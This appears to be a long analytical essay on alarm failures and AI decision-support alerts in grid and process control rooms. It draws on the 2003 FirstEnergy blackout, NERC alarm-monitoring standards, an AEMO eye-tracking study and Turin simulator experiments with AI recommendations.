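FirstEnergy could not have shed 1,500 MW quickly, because it had no automatic load shedding in the area and could disconnect few customers by remote control. After the blackout, NERC ordered it to develop the ability to shed that amount within ten minutes. If FirstEnergy had had this ability in 2003, its operators would have had to decide by about 15:55. Operators who had found the loss of Harding–Chamberlin by 15:10 would have had about 45 minutes to decide, while those who first understood their situation at 15:45 would have had ten.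 Nobody in the control room could have known this deadline, because nobody had calculated when Sammis–Star would fail.

Knowing about the alarm failure might not have been enough. The shift supervisor told his manager at around 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, yet in the next 20 minutes the company neither declared an emergency nor shed load. Its operators had never experienced a major disturbance and had received no simulator training for one.

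The blackout also had causes outside the control room. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and NERC considers it extremely unlikely that the three lines would otherwise have failed so close together. The company had not properly studied the weaknesses of the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and it operated that area at voltages that left too little margin. MISO lacked working tools to diagnose the trouble, and MISO and PJM had no effective procedure for a problem near their common boundary. NERC argues that each cause it lists was necessary and that removing any one could have prevented the blackout. The control room evidence supports the more modest claim that an early warning of the alarm failure would have given the operators a chance to act.

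### What a fallback status line must contain

A fallback status must cover what happens if an approval is missing and whether the tool itself is working properly. The events at FirstEnergy suggest five things the status should include.

The restart at 15:08 shows why a list of running programs is a poor test of whether a tool is working, since a program in an endless loop is still running. A better test is a heartbeat, a regular signal that stops when the tool fails. For an alarm system, a separate monitor could send a harmless test alarm through the software every 30 seconds and check that it reaches the operator's screen, a test the stalled program could not have passed.

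The useful time to display with a value is when it was last measured, because a screen can keep redrawing an old value. FirstEnergy's charts kept moving after 14:54 even though their data had stopped updating.

At 14:14 the operators lost their alarms but kept their measurements and remote switching. A message such as "SYSTEM FAULT" would not have told them which functions were lost, so they would have had to guess which screens they could still trust. At 14:54 they also lost the charts and the automatic control that adjusts power stations' output to match demand.

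A message at 14:41 that the backup server had taken over would have been accurate but dangerously reassuring, because the backup had inherited the frozen program. The status line should name a replacement only after that replacement has passed the same test as the original. If no program has taken over, the status line should assign the job to a person.

**What to check by hand.** Without alarms, operators have to look through many screens for values that have changed, and the Task Force notes that the relevant ones are hard to pick out quickly. At 59 seconds per screen, ten screens take almost ten minutes. The line should therefore specify a few checks, in order of importance, and how often to repeat them.

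### The display at 14:14, 14:30 and 15:00

A heartbeat and a data timestamp detect different failures, as the afternoon's events show. The table is based on the 30-second test above, with a warning after two missed signals.

| Time | What the operators had | What a heartbeat would have added | What timestamps would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm, then silence | By about 14:15, a warning that alarms had stopped | Confirmation that the measurements were still current |
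| 14:30 | No alarm for the brief loss of Star–South Canton at 14:27 | The same warning, now 15 minutes old | "Last alarm 14:14", which could also mean a quiet quarter of an hour |
| 15:00 | Slow screens and flat lines on the charts | A warning that both servers had failed | "Last reading 14:54" on every frozen chart |

Because the measurements stayed current, timestamps on them would not have revealed the original alarm fault, though they would have confirmed to operators that the line readings were safe to use. A heartbeat signal that covered only the alarms would not have revealed the frozen charts.

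At 14:30 the warning would have changed the meaning of AEP's call two minutes later. An operator who knew that the alarms were dead could not have used their silence to dismiss a report from the other end of the line. By 15:00 a complete status message, invented here, might have read:

> ALARMS STOPPED WORKING at 14:14. No backup is producing alarms. Line and breaker readings are current, but screens may take a minute to load. Wall charts stopped at 14:54. A backup controller has been adjusting generation since 15:00. Check all 345 kV lines by hand now and every five minutes. Ask MISO and AEP to report any line trip.

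An operator who followed it would probably have found Harding–Chamberlin out of service by about 15:10, more than 20 minutes before the next line failed. NERC also concluded that the screens still available would have shown this loss shortly after 15:05. The instruction to call MISO and AEP matters as much as the manual checks, because both organizations were still receiving good data from FirstEnergy and could have watched its lines more closely.

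### Fluent output from old inputs

An AI tool can keep producing complete, confidently worded messages after its inputs have stopped, which is harder to notice than silence. In 2003, MISO's flowgate monitoring tool, a conventional program, had this weakness. It calculated whether losing one line would overload another, but it took its list of lines in service from a NERC database that some companies updated only once a day.

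After the Harding–Chamberlin line disconnected at 15:05, the tool continued to treat it as available. According to NERC, with correct data the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload the Star–Juniper line. MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36 to warn what would happen if Hanna–Juniper failed, four minutes after it had failed.

MISO's state estimator also received wrong information about lines, but its failure was easier to see. When its model of the grid wrongly included a disconnected line, the measurements did not fit the model and the estimator could not reach an acceptable solution, which prompted engineers to look for the error. MISO also had a silent failure, because an analyst who had switched off the program's five-minute timer during a repair forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Nobody discovered this until about 14:40.

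Suppose FirstEnergy had used an AI system to summarize its alarm log for the operators. At 15:00 the log would have contained nothing after 14:14, so the system could have summarized it accurately and still have written, wrongly, that the grid had been quiet for the past 45 minutes. A system that also read the line measurements might have caught the error, provided its designers had made it compare them with the log.

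The time at the top of an AI alert can also mislead. In the opening example, the battery had about 86 minutes left at 14:10, and the request for the turbine was due by 14:47. If the charge reading freezes at 14:20 and the AI repeats its calculation at 14:40 using the old charge, it will overestimate the battery's remaining time by 20 minutes and move the deadline to 15:07. The alert might begin "As of 14:40" because the AI ran then, even though the charge reading dates from 14:20. If the operator waits until 15:07, and approval and start-up take the planned 40 minutes, the turbine will be ready at 15:47, but the battery will probably have run out at 15:36.

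The alert should therefore display the age of the oldest input that matters to the recommendation, here "battery charge last measured 14:20". Once that input is too old, the tool should withdraw the deadline and the recommendation, because a small warning beside a confident instruction is easy to miss. For example:

> NO CURRENT FORECAST. Battery charge last measured 14:20. Do not use the 15:07 deadline. The last valid deadline for the turbine request is 14:47. Call the battery site for the present charge.

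A separate program should produce this message, since a stalled AI cannot report its own failure. The age limit is hard to choose. Grid data are often a little late, and a tool that withdrew its advice over every late reading would be useless and would add to the alarms. Setting a separate limit for each input would help. A battery's charge may need updating every minute or so during an emergency, while its rated capacity can safely be months old.

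### From recommendation to standard

The Task Force recommended mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, better real-time tools and yearly independent tests of the systems that control rooms depend on. It also recommended that computer support staff at FirstEnergy and MISO be barred from changing how well a monitoring tool works without the operators' knowledge and consent. NERC ordered FirstEnergy to repair the alarm software and run contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes. It also required at least five days of emergency training for operators across the industry.

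A specific rule on failed alarm systems took much longer. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires every transmission operator, and every organisation that balances generation with demand, to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators. NERC considered the 2003 blackout report, among other documents, for these standards. According to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*, the US energy regulator issued its order on them on 22 September 2016, 13 years after the blackout.

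NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), which explains the current version, gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples and adds that a stalled alarm processor must not disable the monitor. The standard also requires companies to have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the results of the analyses they use to assess the grid, and to show that quality to operators. The criteria for the data may include whether a measurement has failed to update within a set time.

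The rules remain in use. In 2026 the New Brunswick regulator's list, NBEUB's *Reliability Standards*, still included the version for coordinators. A newer NERC project would extend operators' real-time monitoring to individual plants that connect through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). Control rooms also still lose monitoring or control. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists nine categorised events on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, three of them in category 1h, NERC's class for such losses.

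The alarm rule would have applied to FirstEnergy's failure at 14:14, but it requires only a notification. It sets no deadline for the notification and does not require it to list the lost functions, the replacement and the checks to make by hand. A company could apparently comply with an alarm that reads "ALARM PROCESSOR FAILED". It is less clear how the rules apply to AI tools. If a company uses one in its required assessments of the grid, the rule on showing the quality of analysis results should cover it. An AI that only offers advice alongside those assessments may fall outside the rule, even if operators come to rely on it as FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarms.

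## What operators do after an alarm: an eye-tracking study at Australia's grid operator

FirstEnergy's operators were in trouble because their alarms had stopped, but operators who do receive alarms still have to find out what each one means. In a study in a training room at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), a control room specialist spent two and a half minutes investigating one line trip and switched between displays 14 times. A Monash University team carried out the study with AEMO and reported it in *Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, May 2026).

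### Recording where operators look

AEMO runs the power system and wholesale electricity market of eastern and southern Australia from two control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland. Regional companies own and operate the lines, so AEMO's operators do much of their work by phone and through constraints, which are limits the market's computer applies when it sets each generator's output. After a line trips, an operator may have to switch to different constraints so that the remaining lines do not overload.

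Each operator has seven screens and arranges the windows on them freely. The training scenarios used 28 applications, 10 to 12 of them heavily.

Two people took part in the recorded training day, an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five. They worked together through three simulated situations of about an hour each: an ordinary shift with minor outages and trips, a shortage of reserve generation in New South Wales, and sudden faults that needed a fast response. Both wore eye-tracking glasses. Cameras filmed the desks and the room, and six researchers took 270 timed notes.

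The researchers also spent a day in the live control room, where confidentiality ruled out recording. In August 2025 they ran an online workshop in which ten control room staff and stakeholders, including operators, managers and trainers, described what they wanted from a future control room.

Matching a person's gaze to windows that kept opening, closing and moving took a lot of manual work, so the team mapped only three of the six recordings in full. It mapped the whole ordinary shift for both participants but only five minutes of each participant's sudden-fault recording. The study therefore covers routine work in more detail than emergencies.

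### Two and a half minutes on one line trip

The line trip happened during the ordinary shift. The specialist started at the alarm summary and went on to the single-line diagram, a market display and the SCADA measurements. The single-line diagram is a schematic map of the whole network, which AEMO's operators have to memorise. During the investigation, the specialist used four applications and ten interfaces (separate windows within those applications) and switched 14 times, or about once every 11 seconds.

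Eye tracking records where people look but not why, so the questions in this table are inferred from what each display contains. The last row belongs to a longer task described below.

| Display | What the operator probably wanted to know | What an alert could have included |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm summary | Which line tripped, when, and whether other alarms have the same cause | The line, the time and the number of related alarms |
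| Single-line diagram and substation views | Which breakers opened and which routes are left for the power | Breaker positions at both ends and the remaining routes |
| Market display | Whether the trip has changed generation or flows between regions | The change in megawatts |
| SCADA measurements | Whether neighbouring lines and voltages are within limits | The most heavily loaded neighbour and the time of the reading |
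| Constraint management | Which market limits now apply and whether they are in force | The constraints needed and their present status |

All of this was available to the operator, only in different windows. Copying a breaker position or a line's loading into a message does not require AI. Grouping the alarms that share a cause is harder, and so is working out what the next failure would do, although contingency analysis already does the second. A message that combined them might read as follows (the example is invented):

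> LINE 7 TRIPPED at 10:02 and has not reclosed. Breakers at both ends are open. Eleven other alarms are consistent with this trip. Line 8 is at 82% of its limit (10:03 reading). If Line 8 also trips, Line 9 will overload. The constraints for "Line 7 out" are not yet in force.

The message leaves out why the line tripped and whether it is safe to switch back on. No screen is likely to show that a tree is lying across the wires, so the operator would still have to phone the company that owns the line.

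The second task that the researchers analysed closely lasted six and a half minutes and combined an alarm investigation with a change to the constraints. The specialist began with the same four applications in the same order, then used five more interfaces, switching 12 times in all. That is about one switch every 32 seconds, a third of the earlier rate, probably because the specialist needed longer at each window to read or enter constraints. This task may still have been the harder one, so the number of switches alone is a poor measure of effort.

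Operators cannot investigate every alarm this way. At the FirstEnergy desk's average of 33 alarms an hour, spending two and a half minutes on each would take more than 80 minutes every hour. They have to dismiss most alarms based on a single line of text, which is a good reason to put more of the answer in that line.

Some of the 14 switches may have been useful, though. An operator who looks from the alarm list to the live measurements is also checking one against the other, and such a check might have exposed the false valve reading at Milford Haven. An alert that replaced all the switches would remove these checks too, so it would be safer to link each fact in the alert to the display it came from. Goodwin and colleagues did not separate searching from checking, or test whether fewer switches lead to faster or better decisions.

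It is also hard to know how typical the numbers are. Over the same two and a half minutes, the less experienced operator kept several small alarm windows open and made little use of the regional market summary, while the specialist had one alarm window that filled half a screen and used the summary heavily. The two had divided the work between them, so their differences could come from experience, role or habit, and a study of two people is too small to show which.

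The training room also affected what the participants did. Only one of the seven screens accepted changes, so they often moved windows onto it. Goodwin and colleagues report that live operators also take most of their actions on that screen. But *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022), a study of AEMO's Brisbane control room, found that live work often stayed on one screen for long periods, while training exercises spread it over several. The training room also lacked the live room's overview dashboard, which might have answered some questions at a glance. Fourteen switches may be more than a line trip takes on a quiet day, and nobody has counted the switches in a real emergency.

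### Finding the right page of the procedure

After working out what happened, AEMO's operators have to find the instructions, because they follow strict written procedures for most of their actions. In 2022 these procedures were Word documents that weren't linked to the alarm or to any other application, and operators had to find them by hand among hundreds of others.

Afzal and colleagues measured the heart rate, gaze and self-rated workload of three operators during training and normal shifts. One exercise simulated a bushfire that cut Tasmania's grid in two. An operator with 15 years' experience began the second half of the exercise by following a procedure to reconfigure the network. The operator spent about 40 percent of the time on the screen that displayed the procedure, constantly glancing at the other screens where the steps had to be carried out. This operator rated the workload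 at 100 out of 100 and commented that it was too high to do everything required. At times one operator read a procedure aloud while the others carried it out.

Goodwin and colleagues saw the same searching in their own study, where operators opened reference documents and menus by hand, cross-referenced the steps and checked whether they applied to the situation. AEMO staff told the researchers that one procedure, for a remedial action scheme, is about 170 pages long. These schemes respond to faults automatically, for example by disconnecting customers or reducing a generator's output.

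The researchers did not time the searches, so the length of the delay is unknown. The two studies also share several authors and took place at the same grid operator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Even so, a 170-page document is plainly unsuitable to consult while a line is overloading.

The team proposes software that opens the procedure at the right step when an operator investigates an alarm. It would highlight the recommended action, such as putting a constraint into force, and the operator would review and confirm it. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a large language model could identify the situation and find the matching procedure.

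For a common fault, a fixed link from the alarm to the procedure would work as well as a language model, with less risk. A language model would be more useful for combinations of faults that no one had linked in advance, but a wrong match is hardest to spot in those cases. A long procedure may contain several branches that look alike, and an operator in a hurry might confirm a sensible-looking step from the wrong branch. Displaying the conditions beside the step would help. If the screen read "Step 4 applies when Line 7 is out and Line 8 is above 80%", the operator could check both in seconds.

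The confirmation is useful at AEMO because Afzal and colleagues found that the application for managing constraints was slow, had small type and lacked confirmation pop-ups, which made mistakes more likely. However, clicking "confirm" authorises only what the operator has the authority to do. If a shift manager or a network company must also agree, the procedure page has to state that requirement separately.

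### Forty-nine interfaces and one event page

The researchers audited 49 interfaces from the applications in the recorded scenarios. Most displayed tables of text and numbers. The interfaces used at least 15 contrasting colours to highlight data, five background colours and several shades of grey. When operators change windows, they may have to remember that a colour now means something else. Goodwin and colleagues think this inconsistency may contribute to the switching, but did not test this.

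Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) reports similar problems in its control room. It describes its operational data as complex to interpret and spread across different systems. In *Future Operator Console*, a project description, NESO adds that the way information is presented encourages operators to react to events instead of managing the system ahead of time.

An AI tool with its own window would give operators one more interface to learn and check. Goodwin and colleagues propose bringing the material together on an event page that would state what happened, what it affects and what to do next, and open the applications the operator needs. The page would build on an earlier stage of the research programme, reported in *Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024), which grouped related alarms and looked for the most similar past event.

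The suggested next steps would come from software trained on historical logs. Logs record what operators did, which may not have been the best choice. The page should therefore show whether a suggestion comes from an approved procedure or from past habit.

The event page covers the condition, the consequence and the action. As proposed, it does not include a latest decision time, a fallback status, or an approval requirement beyond the operator's own confirmation. For the line trip above, an operator could learn from the page that Line 9 was at risk but not how long they had to act.

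Three or four AEMO staff rated the proposals with the researchers over two sessions, giving each one to five stars for priority and for feasibility. Feasibility meant, loosely, whether the benefit would justify the cost of building and supporting it. These are the ratings most relevant to alerts, with the stars turned into words:

| Proposal | Priority | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures that open at the right step | High | Medium |
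| Short reasons for every AI suggestion | Medium to high | Medium |
| Event page | Medium | High |
| One view with all the usual displays for a task | Medium | Medium to high |
| Dashboards that staff can build quickly, as a stopgap for the event page | Medium | High |
| Consistent colours and layout | Low to medium | High |

Two uses of AI in the second row, grouping related alarms and searching procedures, had high priority. But the team continued with the last two rows because they were the most feasible. That is reasonable for a short project, but it means the procedure search tool, which AEMO's staff wanted most of the six, is still only an idea.

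CSIRO, the national science agency that funded the work, listed "Prototyping and Evaluation" as a project phase in its interim report, *Control Room of the Future* (2025). In the final report, that phase consists of refining the recommendations with AEMO and writing design guidelines, and includes no trial in which operators used the procedure tool or the event page. According to the project's web page, Monash University's *Control Room of the Future*, funding continues into 2027 and the current work is on network diagrams and new display technologies.

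Goodwin and colleagues consider their findings valid for control rooms in other countries and industries. Their best support is a second workshop, where about 60 people from Australian control rooms in electricity, gas, water, and fire and rescue expressed many wishes similar to those of AEMO's staff. This is decent evidence that the frustration is shared, but it cannot establish that the proposed tools would relieve it.

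### A short reason first, with detail on request

Goodwin and colleagues want operators to see a short, readable reason for every AI suggestion. Four of their 25 design guidelines cover these explanations. A tool should show the factors behind a prediction visually, for instance as bars whose length represents each factor's influence. It should give its uncertainty as a range or confidence level instead of a single figure. The technical detail should suit the reader. The tool should present a summary first and the fuller reasoning on request, an approach known as progressive disclosure.

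The battery alert in the opening example ran to about 80 words. A version that followed the last guideline might need half as many:

> ASK THE SHIFT MANAGER BY 14:47 to start the gas turbine. Otherwise, Battery 2 could run out as early as 15:27, leaving 80 MW of demand unsupplied. The alternative is to cut demand by 40 MW. The AI will not start anything without approval. Load shedding stays armed. The battery data is from 14:10.

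The operator could click to see the other details, which are the line trip that caused the problem, the central estimate of 86 minutes, the demand forecast, and the half hour the turbine needs. The operator can do without these at first because the deadline already accounts for them.

The right content for the summary can change during an event. The demand cut needs ten minutes' notice, so its own deadline is 15:17 at the latest. At 14:10 that deadline can stay in the detail, but once 14:47 has passed without a request, it should move to the top of the message.

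The team also suggests that critical information should take no clicks to reach and should stay visible without scrolling, which limits how much a designer may hide. The age of the battery reading belongs in the summary, because an operator who trusts an outdated deadline has no reason to click for more detail.

The guideline on progressive disclosure comes from earlier research on explaining AI, not from a trial at AEMO. Such a trial would need to record how often operators open the detail when the summary is wrong, because operators who read only the summary will be faster whether or not the advice is good.

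## Four interfaces compared: the Turin simulator experiments

AEMO has not yet tested the procedure tool or the AI explanations that its staff wanted. In a related test at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, 92 people dealt with faults in a simulated chemical plant. Some had paper instructions and an unsorted alarm list, while others had an AI that diagnosed the fault and proposed what to do. The AI helped people deal with simple faults faster but gave them little measurable help in an alarm flood.

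### The plant, the faults and the groups

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections, from the methanol tank to the absorber where water takes up the product, and 80 possible alarms, some deliberately irrelevant (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Each participant worked alone at three screens. The middle screen showed the whole plant, the left one a single section in detail, and the right one the alarm list and other support.

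Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students and professors among them, and their average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then faced three faults of 15 to 18 minutes each, always from the easiest to the hardest:

- **Tank pressure control fails.** A pump keeps drawing methanol from the tank, so the participant has to let nitrogen in by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air can enter and form a flammable mixture.
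- **The main nitrogen supply fails.** The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- **A cooling control fails.** The reactor may overheat, and alarms flood in. Nobody can repair this fault from the control room, so the participant has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor cool while a field operator works on it.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last.

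| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked, all white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked in red, orange and yellow | Paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked | On screen | Yes |

### How the AI derives a recommendation

The AI combines two models, which Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. The main one is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links faults, operator actions, physical values such as pressure, and outcomes such as tank implosion. The developers based the probabilities on the plant's physical equations.

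The diagram detects a fault by looking for readings that rarely occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 percent of the time and that the flow is low 10 percent of the time, mostly when somebody is controlling it by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9 percent of the time, but in this plant they coincide only 1 percent of the time. The model calculates

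conflict = log(product of the separate probabilities ÷ joint probability)

which here is log(0.09 ÷ 0.01), or about 2.2. Any value above zero counts as a conflict. The model then adds a possible fault to the evidence. If a failed controller has a probability of 1 percent, and the failure, automatic mode and low flow coincide 0.9 percent of the time, the result becomes log(0.0009 ÷ 0.009), or about −2.3. The conflict has gone, so the model diagnoses a failed controller.

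To choose an action, the model calculates the expected utility of each option, which is the value of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

EU(action) = Σ U(action, outcome) × P(outcome given the evidence)

Suppose air in the tank carries a penalty of 100 points and manual control a penalty of 1. If air enters with a probability of 60 percent under automatic control and 5 percent under manual control, the expected penalties are 60 and 6, and the model recommends manual control. The model also predicts the pressure ten steps ahead, using each prediction to calculate the next.

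The diagram sorts values into bands, so it can recommend only a range for a valve setting. A second model supplies the exact number. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and scores higher the closer it keeps the plant to its targets. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that if this number falls outside the diagram's range, the participant sees only the range. This is a useful safeguard because engineers can inspect the diagram but not the second model.

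The participant saw the result in a suggestion box, sometimes before any alarm had sounded. The box gave the cause, the possible consequences and a shortened procedure. The experiment compared having the box with not having it, so it cannot show which part of the message helped.

The developers also built the AI for the three faults in the experiment. They thought it infeasible to model the whole process for the cooling fault, so they modelled only that scenario. The participants therefore received advice under favourable conditions, without the unforeseen faults that caused serious trouble at Milford Haven and Toledo.

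### Faster on simple faults, little better in a flood

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the simulator logs of 87 participants. They compared each group with the next and reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interfaces had no effect.

The AI's clearest effect was on speed. In both tank faults, participants with the AI took manual control and cleared the low-pressure alarm sooner than those who had only on-screen procedures (p < 0.001 for both). In the nitrogen supply fault, they also switched to the backup sooner (p < 0.001), chose more accurate settings (p = 0.001) and had better outcomes for the tank (p = 0.004). But the AI group often learned of the fault before the alarm, so an early warning without advice might have produced part of this gain.

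In the cooling fault, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). Error rates did not differ significantly between the AI and on-screen groups for any of the three faults.

Ranking the alarms reduced errors in the cooling fault (0.034) but not in the tank faults, where few alarms sounded. Participants with unranked alarms sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical. Moving the procedures from paper to screen shortened response time in the first fault (0.029) but did not significantly change the error rate in any fault.

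The researchers ran 96 of these tests without adjusting for their number, and about five would give p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The AI's effect on speed is far too strong to be a chance result, but the effects of ranking and on-screen procedures could be.

Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. In the tank faults, success meant the pressure was normal or recovering at the end and the plant had not shut down. In the cooling fault, it meant the reactor had not reached its highest temperature alarm.

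| Fault and model | Unranked, paper | Ranked, paper | On screen | On screen with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure, Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tank pressure, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Nitrogen supply, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Cooling, Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
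| Cooling, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

For the cooling fault, the Bayesian network and the regression rank different interfaces first. Amazu and colleagues emphasise the Bayesian network's result and suggest that paper may suit complex situations because it is simple and familiar. But the gap between 0.52 and 0.31 is about five people in a group of 23, and the direct comparison of paper with on-screen procedures found no significant difference (0.555). The regression's steady rise is no more convincing, because the regression appears to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which would favour a steady rise or fall whatever the participants did. The only consistent result for this fault is that participants with unranked alarms did worst in both models. For the nitrogen supply fault, both models rank that group last and the AI group first.

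Participants' ratings support ranking alarms more strongly. Amazu and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how well the interface helped them tell the alarms' priorities apart. In the cooling fault, the average was 2.19 with unranked alarms, against 4.14, 3.68 and 3.62 in the other groups. The average rating for the usefulness of the procedures in the same fault fell from 3.62 in the first group to 3.10 in the AI group, but the differences between groups were not significant.

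### Working with and without the AI: 47 participants

Abbas and colleagues compared people who had on-screen procedures and the AI with people who had on-screen procedures alone, 47 in total. These participants came from the same experiment, so the results examine the AI's effect more closely but do not independently confirm it.

On average, the AI group reacted and recovered faster, chose more accurate settings, faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group scored lower on situation awareness, and Abbas and colleagues warn of possible over-reliance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the same trade-off and suggest that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the system.

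The evidence for lower awareness is weaker than that for faster reactions. Abbas and colleagues present it as a difference between averages, with no separate significance test, and in the abstract and conclusion they write that awareness increased. The measurements also have problems:

- During each fault, an observer asked questions and scored the answers. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm to check first, while those with it had to say what the AI's advice was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, instead of around the sixth. The two sets of scores are therefore hard to compare.
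- After each fault, participants rated their understanding, the demands of the situation and the attention they had available. The main paper scores this as understanding minus the excess of demands over attention. Abbas and colleagues print a formula of demands minus attention, under which a lower score would mean better awareness.

The experiment also could not test whether participants would accept wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as the best possible and measured how far participants strayed from them, so a participant who followed every suggestion blindly would have scored well.

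Within the AI group, participants who followed the advice more closely had better awareness and performance, but a higher workload. Following advice closely does not, therefore, always mean paying less attention. More attentive participants may have been better both at following the advice and at the rest of the task.

The AI's advice was also hard to follow during the cooling fault. The recommended water temperature rose and fell in a wave, so participants had to keep changing the setting while handling a flood of alarms. The AI group was less accurate and had a higher workload than in the simpler faults. A program can make such adjustments continuously, but advice to a person should be practical to carry out, such as a single setting to hold for the next five minutes.

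### Where participants went wrong

Observers also noted what participants did with the alarms, procedures and advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe participants' errors but rarely count them, so their observations are good evidence that a particular mistake can happen but weak evidence of how common it is. The design rules below go beyond what the experiment tested, because nobody compared an interface that followed them with one that did not.

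Several participants did not see the AI's advice at first. The suggestion box was at the bottom of the right-hand screen, and when a suggestion arrived before the alarm, they had no other reason to look there. The AI should show urgent recommendations where the operator is already looking, such as at the top of the alarm list, and play a sound with them. The AI group reacted quickly, which suggests that most people noticed the advice in time, so the case for this rule is moderate.

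Participants often failed to press the button for acknowledging the AI's advice. Pressing it meant accepting the advice, whereas acknowledging an alarm normally means only having seen it. This double meaning may have contributed, though nobody tested that. Buttons should have labels that describe their effect, such as "Seen" and "Accept". The frequent misses are also good evidence that a system should never treat a missing click as consent or refusal, because the operator may have overlooked the button or may already be doing the work.

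In a related slip, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window. Both buttons were blue. This single case is enough to justify giving "Approve" and "Dismiss" different colours and keeping them apart, because the change takes little effort.

Some participants skipped crucial steps while following the AI and failed to fix the fault. The message should list each step separately and use plant readings to mark which ones are complete. If the nitrogen valve is still in automatic mode, the step "switch to manual" should stay marked as incomplete, even if the operator has clicked it as done. This finding directly supports showing unfinished steps, but checking them automatically requires reliable sensors. At Milford Haven, automatic checking would have wrongly marked the outlet valve as open.

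Some written procedures told participants to take an action and then monitor the plant, without saying for how long. Under time pressure, participants were tempted to act again immediately. Amazu and colleagues recommend giving an exact duration. Where the duration is uncertain, the message could give a range, the reading to watch and the time at which to try something else. This finding applies to AI messages only by analogy, but the analogy is close, because an operator who has just asked for a gas turbine also has to know how long to wait before concluding that it has failed to start.

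Participants who were unsure what the advised actions would achieve often decided that the actions weren't working and tried something else, sometimes the wrong thing. A slow remedy and a failed one look the same for the first few minutes, so the alert should state the expected effect and when it should appear, then report whether it has appeared. The researchers added a message at the end of the test confirming success or failure, and participants found it helpful. This only modestly supports feedback in general, because the message came too late to change what anyone did.

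**Apparent conflicts with the procedure.** The AI's advice was a shortened version of the written procedure, adapted to the current situation. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two disagreed, and observers saw people stop using the AI after such conflicts. This is fairly good evidence that the apparent conflicts led them to stop. The message should name the procedure it follows and explain any missing steps, though it is still unknown whether a reference to the procedure would have kept participants using the AI.

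In the battery example, suppose the shift manager approves the turbine start at 14:20. An invented follow-up message could apply the last three rules:

> TURBINE STARTING, approved 14:20. Expect no output until about 14:50. Battery 2 will keep discharging until then. If there is no output by 14:55, ask the shift manager about the 40 MW demand cut. This follows Procedure 12 from step 4. Steps 1 to 3 are complete.

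In the cooling fault, participants were supposed to call the supervisor, who would tell them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm. None of them did so. Some didn't call, and those who did still responded to other alarms. An instruction given once by phone is easy to forget when many alarms are sounding. The display could keep it visible and move the less important alarms to another list. This is one of the few errors with a clear count, but it came from a single scenario in which the other alarms kept sounding.

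Amazu and colleagues propose that operators see the AI's suggestions only on request, when they cannot resolve the problem themselves. This might protect awareness and skill, but operators would lose some of the early warning that probably helped participants in the tank faults, and they might not see a deadline until it had passed. A compromise would be to show the condition, the consequence and the latest decision time immediately, and let the operator open the recommended action. The Turin experiment did not test that arrangement.

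### Predicting failure from the logs

Later analyses tested whether software could detect from the logs that an operator was about to fail. In the log analysis by Amazu and colleagues, the Bayesian network classified 89.5 percent of attempts correctly. About 72 percent of the attempts succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right about 72 percent of the time.

The number of alarms was the most informative measure, followed by the type of fault. The interface group carried very little information. Reaction time did not help at all, which weakens the case for judging an AI by how quickly people respond to it. The number of alarms is partly a result of failure, because a worsening plant sets off more of them.

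When the researchers added the participants' questionnaires to the analysis, high self-rated awareness and low workload predicted success. If the AI does reduce awareness, that could offset some of its benefits. But participants filled in the questionnaires after each fault, and a participant who has just overheated the simulated reactor is likely to rate their awareness as low.

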